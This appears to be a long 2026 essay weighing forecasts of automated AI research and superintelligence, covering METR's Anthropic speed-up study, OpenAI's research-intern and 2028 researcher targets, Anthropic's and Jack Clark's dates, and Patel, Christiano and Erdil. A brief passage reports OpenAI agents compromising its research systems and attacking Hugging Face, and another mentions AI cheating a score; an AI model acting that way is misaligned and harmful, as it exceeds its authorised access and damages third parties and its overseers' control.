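Doubling the computing power for experiments multiplies software progress by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Larger training runs also contribute to overall progress, so if software accounts for two-thirds of it, overall progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.24, with no help from AI. To make overall progress 1.9 times as fast under the same assumption, researchers would have to work 4.7 times as fast with the usual amount of computing power, but only 2.7 times as fast with twice as much.

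*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% after this adjustment, which would mean AI is multiplying the pace by less than 1.45. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing power its experiments use, so the adjustment is a guess, though probably a correct one. AI could fairly still get credit if the company bought the chips because AI had made them more useful. But the forecast depends more on whether the acceleration can continue, and chips are much harder to multiply than software.

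### Twelve times faster, or 1.3

The staff reports behind some of these estimates are hard to take literally. Cotra compared her own estimate of a tenfold speed-up with a twelvefold figure from informal polls, which Anthropic's employees answered with emoji reactions. METR treated the twelvefold figure as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli tested a lower figure, 7, by asking what else it would imply. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast makes 2.9 times as much software progress. Losing 91% of its computing power for experiments would cancel that gain, and, on similar assumptions, so would losing 98% of its researchers. If the speed-up were real, Anthropic should prefer either loss to giving up its best AI, and Tadepalli doubts its researchers would agree.

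OpenAI asked its own researchers almost exactly this question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best current AI. This implies that the AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. But the alternative was GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answer leaves out whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 provides. The true figure for OpenAI must be higher than 1.3, and Anthropic may be further ahead, but reaching 12 would still require a very large difference between the two companies.

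Google DeepMind's recovery also makes Anthropic's experience look less decisive. Google DeepMind's public models were clearly behind six months ago, but its new Gemini models compete with the best. If internal AI were already giving one company an overwhelming advantage, a competitor with apparently weaker internal models should have found it much harder to catch up. This doesn't contradict METR's measurement, because a competitor could catch up for other reasons even if a company had doubled its own pace. But it is a reason to doubt that METR's finding at one company applies to the whole industry.

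### From AI research to every other job

METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, so its results bear much more directly on the SAR than on TED-AI, which has to match top experts at nearly everything. Tadepalli thinks the disagreement about superintelligence is mostly about the step from the SAR to TED-AI. People who predict later dates often argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it will take time however good the automated researchers are. METR's report provides no evidence against that argument.

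Davidson, whose simple model the group used, made a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). The study moved him strongly toward an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately toward the view that an intelligence explosion will follow. A doubling of the pace with no sign yet of a shortage of computing power is evidence against the view of economists who expected such a shortage to stop almost any acceleration. A shortage could still stop a larger acceleration. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers might need bigger training runs to benefit from them.

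The November forecast for the SAR is therefore better supported than the TED-AI forecast. The evidence from Anthropic makes it reasonable to expect automated AI research earlier than the group did in August, perhaps in 2027. The forecast of up to a 65% chance that TED-AI arrives in the same year also depends on AI progressing from research to every other kind of expert work within months.

### What counts as a deliberate slowdown

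All the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. At the end of that month, Anthropic delayed training its next large model by six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about 6% of the delay.

The difference is so large because a late training run doesn't stop the research. Anthropic's staff and their AI can keep running smaller experiments in the meantime, and the postponed model can include whatever improvements they find. A delay of a few days hardly matters to a forecast with a range of years, so the condition still holds.

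To break it, companies or governments would have to slow the research itself, for most of the industry and for much longer. The group hopes for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, limiting that computing power would be one of the more effective ways to slow the research.

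## OpenAI's target of March 2028 and Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

The AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. OpenAI's own target for an automated researcher is later, in March 2028. Anthropic made a forecast rather than a plan, saying in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Both dates are hard to judge. OpenAI's date is clear, but its milestone is vague. Anthropic described its milestone in some detail but has worded the date in several different ways.

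### An intern first, then a researcher

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, announced two goals on a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information nevertheless called the dates a "very specific prediction". "Plausible" could mean a 20% or a 60% chance, so the announcement is better read as a target than as a prediction.

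Altman said he published the goals because the effects could be so large that the public ought to know. His argument that they were achievable rested mostly on computing power. OpenAI planned to run the researcher on hundreds of thousands of chips, as part of a build-out of about 30 gigawatts costing $1.4 trillion. Pachocki added that deep learning might be less than a decade from superintelligence. The press accounts don't include a calculation for either target month.

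METR's trend gives similar dates, though. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. If an intern's task takes a skilled person three working days, or 24 hours, AI needed 3.4 more doublings. At four months per doubling, it would reach that length in late September 2026. After another 18 months at the same pace, in March 2028, it could do tasks that take a little over three months, about the size of a small research project. OpenAI may have reasoned quite differently, but its dates were not wild guesses by the standards of the time.

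### Hours and dollars

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The most widely repeated figure was that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the hours its agents ran and dividing by eight. The figure therefore measures running time, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as three days of research output. A researcher who leaves one agent running day and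 night gets three agent-workdays for each day of her own work. An hour in which the agent repeats a failed test counts the same as an hour in which it finds an important bug. The figure could also understate what agents do, since AI often finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

Spending is an input too. OpenAI's September figures show that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day and the top tenth more than $7,000, or more than $150,000 and $1.75 million over a year of 250 working days. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI calculated the September figures at the prices it charges outside developers, so doubling those prices would double the spending without any extra research. Still, OpenAI could have sold much of that computing power to customers,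 which suggests that its managers think the researchers' use of it is valuable.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but so did the company's computing power, and more experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries. The same report's evidence about technical support is more convincing. Researchers were asking colleagues for less technical help, and one support team ended its office hours. People rarely give up a human helper unless the replacement works, so this shows that agents are good at fixing research software, which is a useful part of an intern's job but a small part of a researcher's.

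### How often the agents succeed

Success rates come closest to testing the claim. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. In November it published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates for work done without help:

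| Time the task would take a person | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 | 90% success, if the odds keep improving at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | Early February 2028 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | Late January 2028 |

The last column is an extrapolation from OpenAI's figures. On the longer tasks, the odds of success rose from 0.15 to 0.54 in seven months, a factor of 3.6. A 90% success rate means odds of 9, which would take about 15 more months at the same pace. In this projection, the longer tasks reach 90% slightly before the shorter ones, which can't be right and shows how rough a projection from two points is. Harder assignments could also be lowering the measured rates.

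Even so, the figures suggest that March 2028 is a demanding target. At this pace, AI would by then have only just become reliable at tasks that take a person a day, whereas OpenAI wants it to handle whole projects. The agents succeed about half the time on research tasks of around three hours, while METR found that GPT-6 Astra has the same success rate on METR's own tasks of about a working week. OpenAI can meet the target only if progress speeds up or if the target is defined so that people still do much of the work.

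The averages also cover kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI expects that the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and increasingly limit progress.

### Who decides whether OpenAI succeeded

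Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the result and graded itself. The published definition sets no success rate, no limit on human help and no required share of tasks lasting several days, so a system that failed at most such tasks could still meet it.

The claim is probably true by that definition. Plenty of human interns need help with a day's work, and agents that do a third of such tasks alone are a reasonable match for the word. But the company's standard seems to have been higher a year earlier. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Pachocki wanted the intern to handle complete pieces of work and to "reliably propose follow-on experiments". The September definition leaves out proposing experiments altogether, and OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. (That fraction understates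 planning somewhat, because a good plan might take one page and the code for it a thousand lines.)

To its credit, OpenAI published its methods and many of their weaknesses. It disclosed, for example, that it used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. It also acknowledged that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

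The 2028 goal has more room for reinterpretation. Pachocki described a system that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up the results with limited supervision. Kahn expects it to choose its own research questions, while OpenAI's September report mentions only a researcher that works "under human supervision". To let outsiders check the result, OpenAI would have to settle several things in advance:

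- What the work is. Outside scientists could choose new research questions shortly before the test, each of which would take a skilled researcher about three months.
- How often the AI must succeed, with unclear outcomes counted as failures.
- How much help people may give. A one-page brief at the start is very different from a meeting every morning.
- Who judges the results, preferably without knowing which papers came from the AI.
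- How much each project may cost, including the computing power for its experiments.
- Whether an internal prototype is enough, or the system must already be doing a stated share of OpenAI's research.

OpenAI could still choose easy values for all of these. But it would have to choose them before seeing how well its system does.

OpenAI has also restricted its work for safety reasons, but restrictions like these would hardly delay a 2028 target. In July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents had compromised its research systems and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, it restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analyzed, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips and made up about 85% of the drop.

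Pachocki, who announced OpenAI's March 2028 target with Altman, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, Kahn reported. If such slowdowns become common and OpenAI misses its target, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company was being careful or had been too optimistic about the technology.

### Three dates in one forecast

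In its submission to the White House on AI policy, dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic was firmer in the summary on its website, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It also stated without hedging in the submission that the technology would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

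These are different claims. The website's version will be wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by about the end of March 2027. The "as soon as" version only describes how early it might come, so a late arrival can't refute it. Someone could reasonably hold all three views by treating an early date as the best guess and 2029 as nearly certain, but Anthropic gave no probabilities that would show this.

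Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His more recent dates for it are later than early 2027. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Semafor summarized the essay as saying that powerful AI could be two years away. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI with more computing power, continued for "only a year or two longer".

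| Stated | Wording | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025, website | "We expect" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| March 2025, submission | "Could emerge as soon as" | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest |
| March 2025, submission | "Will be built" | By January 2029 |
| January 2026, Semafor's summary | Could be two years away | About January 2028 |
| June 2026, essay | Likely if scaling laws continue | June 2027 to June 2028 |

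The June range starts about eight months later than the website's version and ends about fifteen months later. Amodei didn't present the change as a revision, and readers who remember only that he expects powerful AI "in a year or two" could easily miss it.

### Powerful AI, clause by clause

Anthropic's definition has four clauses, which makes it much easier to check than most uses of "AGI". The first clause, which is the furthest from being met, requires AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. AI has arguably done this in mathematics, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests. The evidence is thinner in other fields. AI is still weak at research that depends on judgment, and OpenAI's agents fail three-quarters of one kind of engineering task when working unaided.

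The second clause covers everything a person doing digital work can use: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. AI systems can work with all of these, though usually no single model handles them all equally well. The clause requires access more than skill, so it is close to being met. But models with access can still perform badly, as their poor results on Epoch AI's office work showed.

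The third clause requires AI to work independently on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed, like a very capable employee. Astra's time horizon of about a working week fits the lower part of that range, but only at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents need help with most research tasks that would take a person half a day or more.

The last clause requires control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Kahn reports Pachocki's view that AI is increasingly commanding robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. The clause doesn't say how well AI must do this, so a lenient judge could consider it already met, though a strict one would want AI to run an experiment from start to finish in an ordinary laboratory.

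Two of the four clauses are therefore more or less met and two are not. With less than four months left, the website's forecast will probably be wrong. But the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it does, Anthropic's forecast will have been off by less than a year, though it was made two years ahead, when many experts expected to wait decades.

### Jack Clark's 60%

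In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 30% for 2027 and at 60% or more by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). He did not expect it in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same estimate after speaking to him, and his view that the trend would, if anything, speed up.

Clark defined the milestone as a frontier model that can autonomously train its own successor. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that the model "could plausibly" do so, which is an easier condition to meet. He also expected someone to demonstrate the whole process with a smaller model within a year or two. That demonstration would be far cheaper, so news of an AI that "trained its successor" would not necessarily mean that his main forecast had come true.

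His argument combines many benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers, scores rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a small training program. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. AI was weaker at improving small language models through further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by human researchers.

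Most of these tests measure engineering. Clark's crucial claim is that AI research is mostly engineering too. In his account, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, and brilliant ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If he is right, an uncreative AI could still improve itself, only more slowly. He thought AI could already automate much of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety". OpenAI's October figures make that look too strong, at least for its own agents, which need help with most of their longer tasks.

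He gave only 30% for 2027 because of doubts about creativity. By his numbers, if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, it has a 43% chance of arriving in 2028. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and need new human inventions.

That conclusion would be too quick. Clark's own forecast leaves about a 40% chance of a miss, and part of that 40% comes from ordinary delays such as a shortage of chips. If a fundamental deficiency would make the milestone impossible by 2028, a miss would leave Clark 90% sure of the deficiency only if he already thought it 36% likely. That would leave only 4% for every other cause of delay.

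A month before Clark's essay, Greenblatt had given about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. Their milestones are similar, and they looked at much the same benchmarks. They differed mostly over how much good judgment AI research needs and how soon AI will have it. Outside forecasters have since moved closer to Clark's view because of the progress METR found at Anthropic in November.

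### Commercial motives and unreleased models

Both companies had reasons to prefer early dates. Altman announced OpenAI's target on the same livestream as a plan to spend $1.4 trillion, which the company could not pay for without investors who believed in rapid progress. Anthropic was asking the government for tighter controls on chip exports to China, more use of AI in federal agencies and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. These requests are more urgent if powerful AI is two years away rather than ten.

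The power request came with another prediction, that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. On Epoch AI's trend, no single site will pass five gigawatts until 2028. A company could link several sites, so the prediction may still come true, but it looks early as well. Two early dates in one document could reflect either bias or an honest overestimate of the general pace of progress.

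Altman has also predicted progress too late. On the livestream he expected AI to make small discoveries in 2026 and big ones by 2028, but in mathematics the big ones came in 2026. Financial interest can't explain the whole difference between company insiders' forecasts and everyone else's. The AI Futures Project has no AI to sell and now gives earlier dates than OpenAI, though it relies partly on Anthropic's data.

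The case for listening to insiders is that they see new models, and how their colleagues use them, months before the public does. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR's study of Anthropic supported the main point in November, although it dated the start of the acceleration to late 2025. Readers who dismissed Amodei's statement as marketing would have changed their forecasts two months late.

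That kind of knowledge doesn't extend very far into the future. When Altman named March 2028, it was 29 months away, and nobody could have learned from OpenAI's internal models what models several generations later would do. Clark wrote that he relied primarily on public information, so his 60% estimate deserves about as much weight as his reasoning does, with little extra for where he works. Insiders may even be worse at long-range forecasts, since people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join an AI company.

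Insiders' statements about what is happening now therefore deserve more weight than their dates for 2028, especially when an outside group like METR can check them. Financial interest probably distorts the definitions of milestones more than the dates. Few people will notice if "reliably propose follow-on experiments" disappears from the description of an AI intern, but they will remember a date, which makes moving it embarrassing.

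Anthropic is now also trying to prevent the milestone that Clark considers likely. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people. Clark attached no condition about deliberate slowdowns to his 60% forecast, so effective limits could make it fail.

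## Dwarkesh Patel's 2028 and 2032, and the move to 2030

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed the chip analyst Dylan Patel in August, doesn't work at an AI company, though many of his guests do. He sets dates by asking which human ability AI still lacks and how long researchers will take to develop it. In 2025 he identified learning on the job as the missing ability and gave even odds that AI would have it by 2032. He still thinks AI lacks it, but in November 2026 he said he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI would first take over AI research.

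| Stated | Milestone | Patel's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | Even odds by 2032 |
| December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after a first version in 2026 |
| December 2025 | AGI: complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | In the next decade or two |
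| Early 2026, as he recalls it | Superintelligence | At least "the better part of a decade" away |
| November 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

### The continual-learning argument

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that companies would automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled, because they could collect data on each task. Patel disagreed in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped then.

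Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up his transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short, language-only tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked and remembering it, but a model started every session at the same level, however much feedback he had given it the day before.

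Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next student. No notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. Models do learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Written summaries of earlier work didn't solve the problem either. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimization because the summary had left out the reason for it.

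Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job matters, but doubted that it was the main obstacle in most work. AI agents at the time did worse at software engineering than people who had only three hours for the task, which leaves little time for learning. He thought the agents were mostly confused. He also saw the gap as one of degree, since AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but was improving at both. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought ordinary extra training would probably be enough.

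### How Patel chose 2028 and 2032

For the tax milestone, an AI has to do the job "as well as a competent general manager could in a week". It must find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority.

Patel thought AI's use of computers in 2025 was about as good as GPT-2's use of language, and that doing the taxes would take the equivalent of GPT-4. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, which would give 2029, but he chose 2028. There was far less training data for using a computer than for language, and an AI might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. But the field had many more chips and researchers than in 2019, and he thought these differences might offset each other.

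Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected AI to do this job by the end of 2026. That is less than four weeks away, and their forecast looks too early because the leading models did so badly on Epoch AI's office tasks. Patel's 2028 still looks reasonable. GPT-6 Astra can already complete METR's week-long software tasks about half the time, but those tasks don't involve following up with people for invoices.

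The second milestone is AI that can pick up any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". Patel's example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He admitted he saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models. But GPT-1 had come out seven years earlier, and he thought another seven years might well be enough to find a way.

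This barely counts as a derivation, because the date it gives moves two years later with each year that passes. In 2027, GPT-1 will be nine years old, and the same reasoning will give 2036.

Patel also shared Todd's view that growth in training computation can't continue past 2030, and wrote that the yearly chance of AGI "craters" after that. Suppose the yearly chance of reaching the learning milestone falls by two-thirds at the end of 2030. A 50% chance by the end of 2032 then implies about a 46% chance by the end of 2030. Raising that 46% to 50% would move the median from 2032 to 2030, so a forecaster with these beliefs could bring the date forward by two years after only a small change of mind.

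### December 2025: no rescue from automated researchers

Six months later, Patel was slightly more cautious. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he expected some company to release a first version of continual learning in 2026. Human-level learning might then take another 5 to 10 years, arriving between 2031 and 2036.

His new evidence was that AI companies were buying practice environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that they would have little reason to do this if they expected to have a model that learns like a human soon, because people pick up new software at work. He accepted that it makes sense to teach the most common tools once, during training. But a job also includes hundreds of small tasks that no supplier could anticipate.

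One of Patel's examples came from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said a model could easily learn this. Patel thought the reply missed the difficulty, because the model would need more training for another lab, which prepares its slides differently, and more again for the next small task.

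Some people who expected AGI within five years answered that the practice environments only had to produce an automated AI researcher, and that a million copies of it could then work out how to learn from experience. Patel called this "super implausible". People had worked on the problem for most of a century, and he couldn't see how AI without "the basic learning capabilities that children have" would solve it.

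Kokotajlo replied that AI only had to speed up ordinary research. If human-like learning was 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and AI could do nearly all the coding within a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to one to three. This assumes research becomes about five times as fast. METR estimated Anthropic's overall speed-up in October 2026 at about twofold, including causes other than AI. A large group of AI agents might also make up for slow learning by pooling what they learn. The agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to master a skill, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. Kokotajlo acknowledged that this wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, because nobody can practice that a thousand times at once.

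### Mathematics as a preview

Patel changed his mind over about three months in the autumn of 2026, but he had been interested in the evidence for longer. The description of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), a June interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, presented AI's progress in mathematics as a concrete picture of what would happen in other fields. In September, in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he discussed what the rapid increase in mathematical results implied for automated AI research.

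He published his new forecast on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The essay begins with signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. Besides METR's study, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

He then describes how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they went from solving minor open problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, which took them 88 hours.

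The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that mathematics is more than proof, and that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of inquiry. Patel agreed, but replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He thought their absence would matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain it.

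He also thought AI research rewards persistence and a knack for connecting ideas from neighboring fields, two strengths AI has shown in mathematics. His example is the transformer, published in 2017, which Douglas believes someone could have invented two years earlier because researchers already had important parts of it, such as the attention mechanism. That is plausible, but it is one success chosen with hindsight. Researchers have also combined known ideas in plenty of ways that turned out to be useless, and an automated researcher would have to test many such combinations too.

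Patel next argues, in a passage Smith (2026) quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that wherever AI could practice thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He argues that AI research has the same properties, so the same thing should happen there. Automated researchers would then work at about ten times human speed, and research on better algorithms would accelerate enormously.

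The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weakest on the cost of checking. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but testing a new training method requires training a model. Suppose checking a proof costs $1 and a small experiment costs $1,000. A budget of $1 million then pays for a million attempts in mathematics but only a thousand in AI research. Some methods also work in small models but fail in large ones, so even a clear result from a small experiment may not be conclusive. Mathematics is good evidence that AI can become superhuman through practice, but weaker evidence of how fast this will happen when each attempt is expensive.

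### The premise Patel dropped

Patel still believes that current AI can't learn a job the way a person does, and that this makes it a poor employee. He no longer assumes that AI needs this ability before it can help invent it. In 2025 he expected human-like learning to come first and lead to superintelligence, as copies of one AI worked in every kind of job and shared what they learned. Now he expects automated research to come first and produce AI that is generally capable in the way people are.

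Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had both proposed that order in their replies to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay in June 2025. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, so a training run of 10^27 operations, which he expected soon, would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, using a similar amount of computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He thought companies would probably automate AI research before building such an AI, by using far more data and computation than a person needs.

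Dropping the premise was reasonable. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can do original research in at least one field while still being unable to edit Patel's videos. But they don't show that AI can solve this problem, and his milestone is unusually slow to test. He wanted an AI editor to understand his channel after six months. An automated researcher could write a new learning algorithm in an afternoon, but would still need six months to find out whether the algorithm passed. Ten consecutive trials would take five years. To reach the milestone by 2030, researchers will need faster tests that predict the result of the slow one well.

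### Patel's answers to the objections

Readers raised several of these problems, and Patel discussed them on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who used AI at work every day, said it performed nothing like the essay described and asked whether Patel had a real job. Patel largely agreed about the present, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that well-scoped coding is a small part of the economy. But he argued that AI only has to be very good at AI research, and that this research will improve everything else.

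This makes the forecast hard to check early. If AI still can't run an office in 2028, Patel can say he never expected it to by then. Evidence against the forecast would have to come from AI research itself, such as AI still needing people to choose its experiments.

Cindy Wu made a more technical objection on X. Before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures what they want and that the AI can't cheat. She thought this was most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that past breakthroughs proved useful well beyond their original test. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

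The video-game test comes closest to answering her, because it directly measures how quickly an AI learns. But a game keeps score and gives feedback within seconds, while a video editor may wait a week to learn what an audience thought and may never learn why.

Wu also argued that much of AI's improvement comes from data and practice environments, and Patel accepted that data is a large part of progress. Patel had sponsored a study by the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data accounted for more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of that better data came from filtering text and generating artificial text. AI researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers presumably could too.

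The study is useful evidence about pretraining, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. In his December essay, Patel had quoted the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars companies were paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers. If AI still needs that kind of help to get good at medicine or law, automating AI research won't be enough. The study also illustrates the problem of expensive experiments, since Patel spent perhaps as much as $100,000 on computing power to answer one question.

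Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, accepts the earlier steps of the argument but not the last. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that AI will be superhuman at engineering large groups of chips within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the resulting models "dramatically different in nature". This is probably the more important objection, because better engineering can speed up many kinds of progress, but Patel's argument requires it to produce an ability that Patel couldn't see how to build in 2025.

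### Christiano's one in three

Three days after his essay came out, Patel published *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the head of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe a 1/3". Superintelligence is a harder milestone than matching the best experts, because he meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

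The estimate applies only "if we do not slow". In longer excerpts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano says it is pretty likely developers will need to slow the process in some way, so his overall estimate should be lower than one in three. For example, if he saw a 40% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out superintelligence within the year, his overall estimate would be 20%.

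He thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive by November 2027, even with full-speed development, but he considers a one-in-three chance far too high to ignore. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can stop other countries from stealing their models and research secrets.

### Erdil's 20% and 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that faster research will keep speeding up further research for long. He debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel summarizes Erdil as giving about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil himself said 10% to 20% over the next three years. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

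Erdil thinks the available evidence is too weak to make a "software-only singularity" likely. In this scenario, a company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, but each better AI uses them more efficiently to build the next. The loop continues long enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

Patel's forecast needs a smaller acceleration, to about six times the usual pace instead of twenty. He expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which lasted about six years. As a rough estimate from Greenblatt's formula for software progress, researchers would have to get about 50 times as much done to reach that pace, if software accounts for two-thirds of overall progress and computing power grows only at its usual rate.

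An AI that works ten times as fast as a person and never stops does the equivalent of 42 forty-hour weeks of work every week. A company could run many copies, so it might well have enough labor. But the copies would all have to share the same chips, and each idea would get about a fiftieth of the usual computing power for experiments. Greenblatt used his formula to study a fourfold speed-up, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for a fiftyfold one.

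Smith summarizes other reasons to side with Erdil. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress has accelerated, but that each further unit of progress has required more research spending. They concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. If so, 50 times the labor wouldn't be enough.

Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence within the next few years above 50%, unless companies slow down substantially. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate afterward, probably by a lot. Current limitations, including how much data AI needs to learn something, would then "melt away" relatively quickly. He made this argument to Patel in 2025. It works only if research inside a data center can fix these limitations, and Lambert's doubt applies to that condition as well.

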